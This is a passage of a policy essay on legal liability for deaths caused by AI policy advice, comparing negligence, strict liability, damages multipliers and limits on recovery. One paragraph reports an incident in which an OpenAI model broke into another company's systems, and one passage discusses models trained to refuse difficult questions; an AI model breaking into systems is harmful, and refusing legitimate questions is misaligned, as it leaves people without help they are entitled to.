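The argument for this rule is that a party at fault, rather than an innocent victim, should bear the loss when another wrongdoer cannot pay. The objections are that a developer with 30% of the fault would pay 99% of the damages, and that families would have a reason to sue any rich company with even a small share of the fault.

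Several liability, however, may weaken deterrence. A developer that expected to owe only 20% of the $20 million expected harm, or $4 million, would skip the $5 million test.

The court also needs a way to set each party's share of the fault. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes judging a user's fault by what was known, or could have been known, about the system's behavior. A ministry that ignored a clear warning about vaccine advice would therefore bear more of the fault. But if the system's logs contained warnings of the danger, the developer could not claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

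### Contracts and open-weight models

An *indemnity* is a promise to cover someone else's liability. A developer might sell its model only to deployers that agree to reimburse it for any damages it owes. The victims' families are not party to that contract, so they can still sue the developer. If the developer faces a $10 billion judgment and the deployer has only $100 million, the deployer can reimburse only $100 million.

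An indemnity from a wealthy deployer is worth more to the developer but may be worse for safety. If a large contractor agrees to cover everything, the developer again has no reason to invest in accuracy that the contractor cannot see. However, De Chiara and colleagues point out that product liability rules, including the EU's new directive, often prohibit companies from using contracts to limit their liability.

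A developer can also indemnify its customers. Microsoft has promised to protect paying customers who are sued for copyright infringement over material its AI software generates. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise could attract customers and give the company a reason to avoid infringement. A ministry could demand a similar promise covering deaths, but a ministry already immune from suit would gain little from it.

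Contracts can also specify who must check the system's output. The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to trained staff with enough authority, but the EU has postponed many of these duties until December 2027. Until then, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, if anything determines whether human oversight is real, it will be contracts.

These arrangements are much harder for *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A developer that gives its model away cannot add the expected cost of liability to a sale price. It may not know that a ministry is using the model, and it cannot withdraw copies already downloaded. It can use its licence to tell users to check the output, but it would rarely know whether they had.

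A liable developer would still have a reason to run the $5 million test before releasing an open-weight model. But if the remaining risk was large, the developer might charge for access or not release the model, and the public would lose the benefits of free access. If open-weight developers were exempt, companies could avoid liability by releasing their riskiest models for free. The law could instead put most of the liability on a deployer that turns the model into an advice tool for governments, since that company has a customer, a price and a specific use to test. This would not help if the ministry downloaded the model itself, because the ministry would be the only deployer and would be immune.

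### Making rivals cover the rest

The law could also spread the cost to companies that did not cause the harm. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when one leading AI company causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the harm, the others should cover the rest. He models the plan on US state associations in which insurers cover claims that a failed member cannot pay.

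Each company's share would depend on its risk, calculated with a formula that might include its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. If the developer in the ministry example can pay only $4 billion, and three rivals account for 50%, 30% and 20% of the rest of the industry's risk, they would owe $3 billion, $1.8 billion and $1.2 billion of the unpaid $6 billion.

Friedman argues that companies exposed to one another's mistakes would monitor their rivals, share safety tools and agree on common standards. They might also insure one another and charge careless companies more. Because such cooperation could raise antitrust concerns, he suggests an explicit exemption.

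A company might take more risks if its rivals will pay for part of the harm. Friedman's main safeguard is to make the company use up its own resources first. He adds that this could backfire if it bankrupted a company close to a major safety breakthrough. The law could instead make rivals pay for harm above a fixed sum and require the responsible company to repay them over time.

The formula may also fail to reward caution, because computing power, model size and revenue measure how large a company is more than how careful it is. A developer could run every reasonable test without reducing its share. Rivals would find it difficult to monitor one another, since they are unlikely to know how well a competitor tested its vaccine advice. They could more easily monitor general safeguards, such as whether a competitor tests its models before release.

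The plan would also have no effect unless a court first held the developer liable. Friedman acknowledges that if courts rarely do so, other companies will have little reason to fear having to pay. This limits the plan's value for indirect harm, where such rulings may be rare.

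## Liability with fault and liability without it

Every way of dividing the bill in the ministry example assumes that a court has held the developer liable. The court's decision may depend on whether the rule is negligence or strict liability. A developer that skipped the $5 million test was careless and owes damages under either rule. The choice of rule matters most when the developer ran the test and still missed the flaw, because only strict liability would then make it pay.

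### How much care a developer owes

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for carelessness, in a case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

In the ministry example, *P* is the 1% chance of bad advice times the 20-percentage-point rise in the chance of ending the programme, or 0.2%. *L* is $10 billion, so *P* × *L* is $20 million. The developer has a duty to run the test because it costs only $5 million.

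Courts should apply the formula to one precaution at a time. Suppose, more realistically, that the $5 million test would leave a tenth of the risk, or $2 million of expected harm, and that a second test could remove the rest for $4 million. The developer has a duty to run the first test, which prevents $18 million of expected harm, but not the second, which costs $4 million to prevent $2 million of expected harm.

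Both liability rules can lead a company to take the right amount of care. In *Liability for Accidents*, the economist Shavell (2005) defines the total cost to society as *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *x* is spending on care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident and *h* is the harm. Under strict liability, the company bears this whole cost, so it spends the amount on care that minimizes it. The developer would bear $20 million under this rule with no test, $7 million with the first test and $9 million with both, so it runs only the first. Under negligence, a careful company pays no damages, so the developer bears $5 million if it runs the first test and $20 million if it runs none, and it makes the same choice.

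The negligence result requires the court to know how much care was right and how much the company took, whereas under strict liability it needs to know only the harm. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives the example of a construction company with an old crane. The company might keep the crane under negligence, because an accident victim would struggle to prove that it needed a newer one, but replace it if it had to pay for every accident. A court might find it just as hard to judge a developer's choice of training data.

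### How much of the activity to do

Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) added the level of activity to this comparison. For a driver, care means paying attention to the road, and the level of activity is how far he drives. Ramakrishnan describes a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The detour exposes more pedestrians to danger, but few judges would let a jury call it careless. If the driver had to pay for any accident, he would take the detour only when it was worth more to him than the added risk.

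In Shavell's model, a company that engages in an activity *z* times gains *b*(*z*). Each time, it spends *x* on care and causes expected harm of *p*(*x*)*h*, so society's net gain is *b*(*z*) − *z*(*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*). The company should stop when doing the activity once more would bring in less than *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Under strict liability it does, because it pays for both the care and the harm. Under negligence a careful company pays only *x* each time, so it engages in the activity too often.

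The developer increases its activity when it sells the advice tool to another ministry. Suppose each sale requires repeating the $5 million test and still leaves $2 million of expected harm. If a ministry offers $6 million, a developer liable only for negligence makes the sale and earns $1 million, even though the expected harm is greater than that profit. Under strict liability, the developer would also have to pay for the harm, so it would not sell for less than $7 million.

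Strict liability can have the opposite weakness when victims also affect the risk. Pedestrians who expect full compensation have less reason to avoid walking beside busy roads. This weakness hardly matters in the ministry example, because the people who die have little influence over the danger.

### Weil's case for strict liability

In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that negligence is difficult to prove because some failures come from behaviour that "current science cannot predict or prevent", so a court could not say what the developer should have done. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) also argues that strict liability rewards developers for finding new safety methods, whereas negligence requires only established ones.

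Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous system can itself be careless. He cites the British judge Lord Reid, who said in 1951 that if a ground cannot host cricket without substantial risk, nobody should play cricket there. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court similarly held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by calling its model's dangerous behaviour unpredictable. Developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions.

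This reply works for systems that are too dangerous to release at all. It does not help the families if the tool was worth releasing and the deaths resulted from the risk that remained after testing, an expected harm of $2 million. They would receive compensation under Weil's rule but generally not under Ramakrishnan's.

#### Abnormally dangerous activities

Weil's second premise is that developing the most advanced AI belongs in the same legal category as blasting and keeping tigers. As Shavell explains, American courts impose strict liability on an activity if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

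Courts may treat even a single company's activity as common if it is pervasive, as when a gas company's pipes run throughout a town. A developer whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users could argue that its activity is common for the same reason, although training looks uncommon because few companies can afford the computing power to train an advanced model. Ramakrishnan adds that dangerous capabilities will become more common as more developers acquire them.

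Shavell would abolish the common-usage condition because it exempts the dangers people face most often from strict liability. He finds no other country that limits strict liability in this way. The condition entered American law through an influential summary published in 1938, and he argues that its drafters invented it.

Even without that condition, the families would have to show that the activity was dangerous enough. Courts have generally applied this form of strict liability to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. Ramakrishnan considers a narrower version that covers only abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, but doubts that courts could decide which capabilities qualify. A model that finds software flaws, for example, helps defenders as well as attackers.

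The ministry's tool would probably fall outside any such line. It produced the deadly advice by summarising evidence and recommending a course of action, which almost every language model can do. A legislature could still impose strict liability on paid advice to governments, but the comparison with dynamite gives courts little reason to do so.

### Treating the AI's acts as the deployer's own

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a different form of strict liability. It responds to an incident in July 2026 in which an OpenAI model broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Under the proposal, whoever deploys a model would be liable for its actions as if the deployer had taken them. If the law required intent, a court would ask whether the AI had it. The rule would apply to criminal as well as civil cases.

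The post's main premise is that regulation works best when it places full responsibility on the party most able to prevent the harm. But in the ministry example, the developer, the deployer and the ministry can each prevent some of the harm. And if a ministry that is immune from suit ran a downloaded model itself, the rule would leave nobody to pay.

The proposal also relies on comparing AI systems to employees, since a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits on its behalf. One commenter prefers a comparison with dogs, arguing that an owner should pay the medical bills when a dog bites someone, but that it would be absurd to treat the owner as having bitten the victim deliberately. Another points out that prosecutors seldom charge a company over a single offence by a junior employee. A third expects individual deployers to set up shell companies to absorb the liability.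 The post's author replies that an AI system is much more like an employee than a dog, and that convicted companies usually pay fines, which would encourage them to invest in safeguards.

Even if the comparison with employees holds, it does not help the families much. Hacking is a crime when a person does it, but giving bad advice in good faith is not. A human adviser would owe damages only for carelessness, so the court would have to decide whether the AI had been careless. The supposedly no-fault rule would then depend on fault.

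Ramakrishnan shows how that inquiry could become awkward. A court might compare the model's error rate with that of human experts, but the comparison becomes circular once most experts use the same model. If the model had repeated an error from a database its developer supplied, the court would have to ask whether the model should have relied on that data. Ramakrishnan would rather have courts ask whether the developer was careless.

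### Benefits that the developer cannot charge for

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because developers capture only part of the benefit they create, so having to pay for all the harm may lead them to withhold useful systems. He suggests that liability has probably driven useful vaccines off the market this way.

The ministry in the earlier example offers $6 million for the tool. If the tool's good advice would also bring $3 million of expected benefit to people who pay the developer nothing, the sale would produce $9 million of benefit at a cost of $7 million, including the test and the remaining harm. A strictly liable developer would refuse the sale because the ministry's offer does not cover that cost. Under negligence, the developer would go ahead because it would not have to pay for the remaining harm and would need only $5 million.

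Whether negligence is the better rule depends on *r*, the expected harm that remains after reasonable care, and *e*, the benefit to outsiders, both in millions of dollars per sale. The developer should sell at any price above 5 + *r* − *e*. Under negligence it sells at any price above 5, and under strict liability at any price above 5 + *r*. The negligence price is closer to the right one whenever *e* is more than half of *r*. Here *r* is 2 and *e* is 3, so negligence does better. If *r* were 20 and *e* stayed at 3, the right minimum price would be $22 million, compared with $25 million under strict liability and $5 million under negligence.

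Weil answers that governments should reward outside benefits with grants, tax credits and prizes rather than by excusing developers from liability for part of the harm, which he considers a poorly targeted subsidy. The example supports him, because exempting a careful developer from strict liability saves it *r* on each sale. The most dangerous tools therefore receive the largest subsidy, regardless of how much good they do.

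Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how a developer trains its model to answer particular questions. When a user asks about safe doses of a common medicine, a strictly liable developer risks a lawsuit if the model answers and the user comes to harm, but loses almost nothing if the model refuses. Only a subsidy for answering that kind of question would change that incentive, and he doubts that any government could design subsidies in such detail.

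A developer could respond to strict liability in the same way, by making its model refuse questions about vaccination programmes. That would prevent the deadly advice, but it would also deny help to ministries that were about to make a deadly mistake on their own.

### When a malfunction is evidence of carelessness

Ramakrishnan accepts that a negligence standard can place too heavy a burden on people with good claims. To reach a jury, the families would normally need evidence of what the developer did wrong and an expert to explain it. Many qualified experts have worked for the leading developers and may still own shares in them. Independent testing organisations depend on those developers for access to their models.

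His solution is a *malfunction doctrine*, under which a clear malfunction is enough evidence of carelessness to put the case before a jury. It resembles an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a jury may conclude that someone in the warehouse was careless without knowing exactly what happened. For an AI system, the doctrine would work as follows:

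1. The plaintiff proves what the model did, perhaps from a log.
2. The judge decides whether it was a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests several possible tests. The behaviour might amount to a serious crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it, violate a clear expectation of safety, or contradict the developer's own specific intentions for the model.
3. If it was a malfunction, the jury may find the developer careless without further evidence, but does not have to.
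4. The developer can respond with evidence that it took reasonable care. In a stronger version of the doctrine, it loses unless it proves this.

The plaintiff still has to prove causation. Ramakrishnan expects that people injured by an egregious malfunction could usually find evidence of carelessness even without the doctrine. The doctrine would save them the expense and uncertainty of doing so, which reduce the settlements they can get.

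Whether the doctrine would help the families depends on the kind of mistake. Ramakrishnan distinguishes a medical chatbot that invents plainly false information from one that suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis. If the ministry's tool invented a report that the disease had disappeared from neighbouring countries, a judge could call that a malfunction. But if it made a reasonable forecast from incomplete data and the forecast proved wrong, the families would need other evidence of carelessness. Much policy advice is closer to the forecast, so the doctrine would probably cover only a minority of indirect deaths.

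Ramakrishnan acknowledges that the doctrine would make negligence more like strict liability. The main remaining difference is that a developer could still win by showing that it had tested the tool properly. He is even open to true strict liability for egregious malfunctions, because they are usually a sign of carelessness.

### Lives saved elsewhere

The problem of outside benefits is especially acute for policy advice, because one system may advise many governments. Suppose a system's bad advice causes 1,000 deaths in one country, while its good advice to other ministries saves 3,000 lives. At $10 million a life, the system has done $10 billion of harm and $30 billion of good.

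Courts generally subtract a benefit from damages only if it went to the person who suffered the harm. A surgeon who carelessly kills a patient owes that patient's family full damages, however many other patients she has saved. Under that approach the developer would owe the families $10 billion.

Under negligence, the 3,000 lives saved could still affect whether the developer was careless. They would be a strong argument against a claim that it should never have released the tool, but they would not excuse skipping the $5 million test, because fixing the flaw would have prevented the 1,000 deaths while still saving all 3,000 lives.

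The same reasoning applies within a single decision. Suppose the ministry spent the money from the vaccination programme on clinics that saved 200 lives. If it could not have funded both, the decision caused a net loss of 800 lives, and that is the figure to use when valuing the test. The lives saved in other countries do not depend on the mistake in this way.

A legislature could still charge developers for their net harm, or pay them for the lives they save. The table compares these rules with charging for gross harm. It assumes that the developer is liable and that a court can measure every effect.

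| Rule | Result for the developer | Cost of causing 100 more deaths | Reward for saving 100 more lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge gross harm | Pays $10 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| Charge net harm, with a minimum of zero | Pays nothing | $0 | $0 |
| Charge gross harm and pay for lives saved | Receives $20 billion overall | $1 billion | $1 billion |

Charging a developer for gross harm gives it a strong reason to run the test, but its only financial reward for saving lives is what ministries will pay. The developer may therefore sell too few tools or make them too cautious.

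Charging developers only for net harm discourages care the most. A developer that has saved 3,000 lives and caused 1,000 deaths could cause 2,000 more before owing anything, so it has no reason to spend $5 million on a test. Saving more lives would let it be less careful. The families of the 1,000 dead would also receive nothing, because strangers in another country had benefited.

Paying for lives saved gives the right incentives for both care and activity, since every death costs the developer $10 million and every life saved earns it the same amount. But the government would have to pay $30 billion in rewards. Proof would also be a problem, this time for the developer, which would have to show that the other ministries would have made worse decisions without its tool. If their own epidemiologists would have saved 2,900 of the 3,000 people anyway, the developer should be rewarded for only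 100.

Developers would also have a strong incentive to publicise their successes, while the families of people killed by bad advice may never learn that an AI system was involved. A reward scheme could therefore pay developers too much for benefits and charge them too little for harm. A modest prize for tools that improved decisions in a controlled trial would be easier to administer and would not affect the families' claims.

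### Where the two sides agree

Weil and Ramakrishnan both want a developer that skips a cheap and effective test to pay for the resulting deaths, and neither would excuse a developer because its model is hard to understand. Both see a need for regulation alongside liability, but Ramakrishnan would rely on regulation much more. They disagree mainly about who should bear the harm that occurs despite reasonable care.

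The size of that remaining harm is the most important fact to establish. If good testing reduced it to $50,000 a sale, the choice of rule would hardly affect how many tools a developer sold. If it were $20 million, and the benefit to outsiders were small, the case for strict liability would be much stronger. Trials comparing ministries' decisions with and without an advice tool could help estimate both the harm and the benefit.

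The choice also depends on how well courts can recognise carelessness. If judges and juries often failed to notice that a developer had skipped a precaution it should have taken, negligence would deter too little, even when the harm was avoidable. Researchers could test this by having experts rate developers' testing as good or poor, then checking whether mock juries given the same records reach the same conclusions.

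Finally, developers might respond to strict liability by finding new ways to make advice more accurate, as Weil expects, or by simply training their models to refuse difficult questions, as Ramakrishnan fears. If a state adopted strict liability for AI advice, researchers could compare models' accuracy and refusal rates on public health questions before and after the change.

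## Setting the size of the penalty

Under negligence or strict liability, a developer that skips the $5 million test expects to pay the full $20 million only if courts award $10 million for each death and every harmful case ends in a judgment. Courts usually award less, and many cases would never reach a judgment, so ordinary damages would lead the developer to spend too little on safety.

### What a death costs

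US regulators now value a death well above $10 million. The March 2026 version of the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) uses $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The figure reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. At $14.2 million per death, the ministry's decision would do $14.2 billion of harm instead of $10 billion.

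Wrongful-death awards can be far smaller. An Oregon jury awarded about $821,000 in compensation for the death of Jesse Williams, who smoked three packs of Marlboros a day, according to Justia's *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007). Only about $21,000 of that was for economic loss. Courts generally don't count the value of a victim's life to the victim. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) considers changing which losses courts can compensate when someone dies.

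At $821,000 a death, the developer would owe $821 million for 1,000 deaths. Its expected bill before release would be about $1.6 million instead of $20 million, so it would skip the $5 million test even if the families were certain to win. Doubling the award to allow for inflation would raise the expected bill to only $3.3 million.

Damages for lost earnings also depend on the victim's income, so a developer would owe less for advice that killed retired people than for advice that killed well-paid workers. That makes sense as compensation, because the workers' families lost more income, but it gives developers less reason to protect retired people. A statute could charge developers the full value of a statistical life for each death, pay the family for its loss, and put the rest into a public fund.

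### Multiplying for the cases that fail

Even with the right price per death, a developer that pays in only some cases will take too little care. Suppose a fraction *q* of harmful cases ends in a judgment, and the developer pays damages *D* each time. Its average payment per harmful case is *q* × *D*. For that to equal the harm, *H*, the damages must be

*D* = *H*/*q*

Polinsky and Shavell's *Public Enforcement of Law* (1998) gives the example of an act that does $1,000 of harm and has a 25% chance of detection. The right fine is $4,000, because a 25% chance of paying $4,000 makes the expected fine equal to the harm. They trace this formula, the harm divided by the chance of detection, to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham in 1789. A 1968 article on crime by Gary Becker did much to establish it in modern economics.

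In the ministry example, the developer owes $4 billion under proportional liability if the programme ends, which happens half the time. If the families prove only one case in four, the expected payment falls from $2 billion to $500 million. Raising the award to $16 billion ($4 billion divided by 25%) brings the expected payment back to $2 billion. The 40% used to calculate the $4 billion already accounts for doubt about whether the advice changed the decision, so *q* should cover only the other reasons a claim might fail.

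#### Why *q* is low and hard to estimate

A claim over indirect harm can fail at several points. Suppose the families have a 50% chance of learning that the ministry used the system, then a 70% chance of obtaining usable records, and then a 70% chance of overcoming the developer's legal defences. Multiplying these gives a *q* of about 25%. If each chance were ten percentage points lower, *q* would be about 14% and the right award would be about $28 billion. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of model legislation, argues that proving negligence is an impossible burden when the evidence of developers' safety choices is kept inside their labs.

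Researchers can compare the number of deaths in car crashes with the number of judgments. They could also count the judgments over bad policy advice, but not the harmful cases that nobody discovered. Auditors could check a random sample of government decisions for harmful AI advice and count how many of the harmful cases led to successful claims, but a court hearing a single case could not.

An error in estimating *q* changes the expected payment proportionally. If a court assumes 25% and the truth is 5%, the $16 billion award produces an expected payment of $800 million, a fifth of the harm. If the truth is 50%, the expected payment is $8 billion, twice the harm. An error of a few percentage points matters most when *q* is small. Lowering the estimate from 50% to 45% raises the award from $8 billion to about $8.9 billion, while lowering it from 10% to 5% raises the award from $40 billion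 to $80 billion.

Weil argues in the AXRP interview that juries need only be roughly right, as long as their awards are not biased in one direction. But unbiased guesses about *q* can still produce biased awards. Suppose the true value of *q* is 25%, and juries are equally likely to guess 5% or 45%. Their awards would average about $44 billion instead of $16 billion.

These errors matter less under a negligence rule, because a developer can avoid the penalty by taking reasonable care. With a *q* of 25%, any award above $4 billion makes the $5 million test worth buying, and a $16 billion award would do so if *q* was above 6.25%. However, Polinsky and Shavell note that courts sometimes find careful defendants liable by mistake. A very large award might then lead developers to take excessive precautions.

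#### When care changes the odds

A fixed multiplier can go wrong even when the court knows *q*. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, imagines a firm with a 1% chance of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage. A precaution would reduce the damage to $5 million, so its expected benefit is $10,000. If the firm has a 25% chance of being liable whether or not it takes the precaution, a multiplier of four makes the precaution worth exactly $10,000 to the firm.

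But a careful firm may be more likely to win in court. If the precaution also lowers the chance of liability to 10%, the firm's expected bill falls from $15,000 to $5,000 without any multiplier, and that $10,000 saving is already the right incentive. A fixed multiplier of four would raise the saving to $40,000, and the firm might spend four times what the precaution is worth.

Courts could avoid this by calculating the multiplier separately for each defendant, using four for the careless firm and ten for the careful one. The careful firm would then owe $50 million for a leak and the careless firm $24 million. Craswell recognises that this might offend people's sense of justice.

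An AI developer could also change *q* by destroying evidence. If the award is fixed at $16 billion and deleting the logs lowers *q* from 25% to 5%, the developer's expected payment falls by 80%. Adjusting the multiplier for the missing logs would raise the award to $80 billion and remove the benefit of deleting them. A court could more easily presume that the missing records would have supported the families.

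### What the US Constitution allows

In an ordinary US tort suit, the additional $12 billion would have to come from punitive damages. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that deterrence ordinarily justifies such damages only when the defendant had a significant chance of escaping liability. Courts instead look mainly at how reprehensible the conduct was. A developer that skipped a test through carelessness, without malice or recklessness, might therefore owe no punitive damages, even if it was unlikely to be caught.

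#### The ratio to compensation

The U.S. Supreme Court's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003) limits the size of the multiplier. Curtis Campbell caused a crash that killed one driver and permanently disabled another. His insurer, State Farm, refused to settle for his $50,000 policy limit and assured him that his assets were safe. A jury then returned a verdict of $185,849 against him. Campbell and his wife sued State Farm, and the Utah Supreme Court approved $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages.

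The Utah court relied partly on testimony that State Farm would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases. The multiplier is based on the same reasoning and would have justified an award of $50 billion. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that this argument had little to do with the actual harm to the Campbells, and held that the Utah court's award violated the constitutional guarantee of due process. The justices set no strict limit, but said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be acceptable, and that the limit may be one to one when the compensation is substantial. They also suggested that a higher ratio might be justified when an injury is hard to detect, which would help the families.

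In the ministry example, $12 billion of punitive damages on top of $4 billion of compensation is a ratio of three to one. A court might reduce the ratio to one to one because $4 billion is already substantial. The total award would then be $8 billion and the expected payment $1 billion, half the harm. Before release, the developer's expected bill would be $10 million. The developer would still pay for the $5 million test, but it would skip a $15 million test that prevented $20 million of harm.

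If the ratio cannot exceed *R*, the total award cannot exceed (1 + *R*) × *H*, so the multiplier works fully only if *q* is at least 1/(1 + *R*). That minimum is 10% for a ratio of nine to one and 50% for one to one. *The Institutional Window* (2026) derives a similar condition for service contracts in which the law limits agreed damages. When the limit is too low, a firm has to make fault easier to prove or use a legal instrument that the limit does not cover. For AI advice, better logs could make fault easier to prove.

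The limit is even tighter when compensation is low. If courts valued each death at $821,000, as in the Williams case, a nine-to-one ratio would produce only $8.2 million per death, which is below the example's $10 million even if every claim succeeded.

#### Harm to people outside the case

The jury in the *Williams* case also awarded $79.5 million in punitive damages, after the widow's lawyer asked it to think about how many other smokers like Jesse Williams there had been in Oregon. The Supreme Court set aside the state court's judgment, holding that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people who are not parties to the suit, because the company cannot defend itself against their claims and the jury can only guess how many victims there were. A jury may still consider the danger to others when deciding how reprehensible the conduct was.

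If only 250 of the 1,000 families sue, their compensation at $4 million each comes to $1 billion. A multiplier of four would raise the total to $4 billion, and the extra $3 billion would represent the losses of the other 750 families. A jury is not allowed to award the extra money on that basis. If all the families joined one suit, they would no longer need that multiplier, but the jury still could not punish the developer for deaths caused by undiscovered advice to other ministries.

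A legislature could avoid some of these problems by setting a dollar amount per death and a multiplier in advance. Companies would then have fair notice of the penalty, one of the Court's main concerns in both cases. Courts also compare punitive damages with the civil penalties for similar conduct, so a high statutory penalty could support a larger award. But if the money went to the government, the penalty would be subject to the Constitution's separate ban on excessive fines.

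Existing punitive damages are weak evidence of how a well-designed multiplier would work. *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages* reports that only 3% to 5% of civil cases in state courts go to trial, and that fewer than 5% of those produce punitive damages. *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* compared US states with and without them and found no significant deterrent effect on accident rates, chemical spills or medical malpractice injuries. That finding is a strong reason not to rely on occasional large verdicts. But those verdicts did not follow the multiplier formula, and the comparison may understate deterrence because a company that sells nationwide can face punitive damages in other states wherever it is based.

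### The next thousand deaths

A penalty should also rise with the harm, so that someone who has already done some harm still has a reason not to do more. Polinsky and Shavell call this *marginal deterrence*. If kidnapping alone carried the same penalty as kidnapping and murder, a kidnapper would have no legal reason to spare the victim.

Suppose 1,000 people have died since the programme ended, and the developer discovers that its advice was wrong. It could spend $50 million to warn the ministry and help restart the programme, which would prevent another 1,000 deaths. The table compares three penalties, assuming the developer has annual revenue of $20 billion and will certainly have to pay the penalty.

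| Penalty | After 1,000 deaths | After 2,000 deaths | Saving from preventing the second 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million per death | $10 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| Flat fine of $100 million | $100 million | $100 million | $0 |
| 5% of annual revenue | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |

Only the penalty per death gives the developer a financial reason to spend the $50 million. Under the other two, it would spend the money only out of conscience or concern for its reputation.

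Setting the penalty as a share of revenue makes it noticeable to a large company, but companies then pay different amounts for the same harm. The developer in the table pays $1 million per death, while one with revenue of $20 million would pay $1,000. The larger company's wealth does not make the deaths worse, and the U.S. Supreme Court has said that a defendant's wealth cannot justify an otherwise unconstitutional punitive damages award. A legislature could make the percentage rise with the number of deaths, but once the percentage reached its maximum, the penalty would no longer deter additional deaths.

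A flat fine works better for a dangerous act than for the deaths that follow. Polinsky and Shavell describe a substandard chemical tank with a 10% chance of a leak that would do $10 million of harm. The government can charge the owner $10 million if the tank leaks or $1 million for using it, and the expected payment is the same. A regulator could likewise fine the developer $20 million for skipping the test, or $80 million if inspectors catch one violation in four. Nobody would have to prove what changed the minister's mind. But this fine would not give the developer a reason to correct the advice after release, so the law would still need a penalty per death. Courts could subtract any fine already paid from the later penalty to avoid charging twice for the same risk.

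Marginal deterrence can also fail at a *harm threshold*, the number of deaths or amount of damage at which a statute starts or stops applying. An Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in April 2026 would limit developers' liability for harms that include the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). At $10 million per death, a developer that met the bill's conditions could owe $990 million for 99 deaths and nothing for 100. Under the Future of Life Institute proposal, strict liability would begin at 100 deaths, so a careful developer would owe nothing for 99 deaths and $1 billion for 100. That developer would have a strong reason to stay below the threshold but no reason under that law to reduce 99 deaths to 50.

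Even a penalty per death stops rising when the company runs out of money. In Noema, Weil points out that a company already facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to care about additional harm. The multiplier means the company reaches that point after fewer deaths. At the proportional rate of $4 million per death, a developer with $20 billion would run out of money after 5,000 deaths. At four times that rate, or $16 million per death, it would run out after 1,250.

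## When the harm exceeds what the company can pay

A company cannot pay more than it has, so raising a penalty beyond that amount does not deter it further. Economists call this the *judgment-proof problem*, after Steven Shavell's 1986 article of that name. A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages it owes.

The $16 billion award in the ministry example was meant to make up for cases that never reach a judgment. The programme ends half the time and the families win one case in four, so the developer has a 12.5% chance of owing the award and an expected payment of $2 billion. If the developer has only $5 billion, its expected payment falls to $0.625 billion. The multiplier then adds only $0.125 billion to the $0.5 billion the developer would have expected to pay under the original $4 billion award.

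Before release, if the system has a 1% chance of giving the bad advice, this developer expects to pay $6.25 million instead of $20 million. It would still buy the $5 million test, but not a $15 million test that prevented the same harm. A developer with less than $4 billion would skip even the $5 million test.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability when damages could bankrupt a company, because taking enough care can free the company from liability entirely. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion might cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety programmes. The table adds the option of no programme. The cost to society is the cost of the programme plus the expected harm, and the cost to the developer is calculated under strict liability.

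| Safety programme | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Cost to society | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $0.4 billion | $205 million |

A strictly liable developer chooses the basic programme. If courts accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, a developer liable only for negligence would choose it, because paying $50 million and no damages is cheaper than paying $60 million. But if courts insisted on the comprehensive programme, the developer would go back to the basic one and risk bankruptcy. With these numbers, the threat of damages alone could never give the developer a reason to adopt the comprehensive programme, since a developer with no safety programme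 expects to lose only $100 million. Ramakrishnan, however, thinks negligence does give it a reason.

### How much a rich developer could pay

The largest developers have far more than $5 billion. Suppose investors value one at $1.75 trillion. That equals $10 million for each of 175,000 deaths, and the $16 billion award would be less than 1% of the company's value.

However, a company's market value is what investors will pay for a share of its future profits, not money it can hand over. That value would fall if investors expected an enormous judgment. Anthropic's annualised revenue was nearly $20 billion in early 2026, according to Lawfare. That would cover 2,000 deaths if the company spent nothing on staff or computing power. Lawfare also doubts that judges can be dispassionate when so much of the economy relies on one party, so a court might hesitate to bankrupt such a company.

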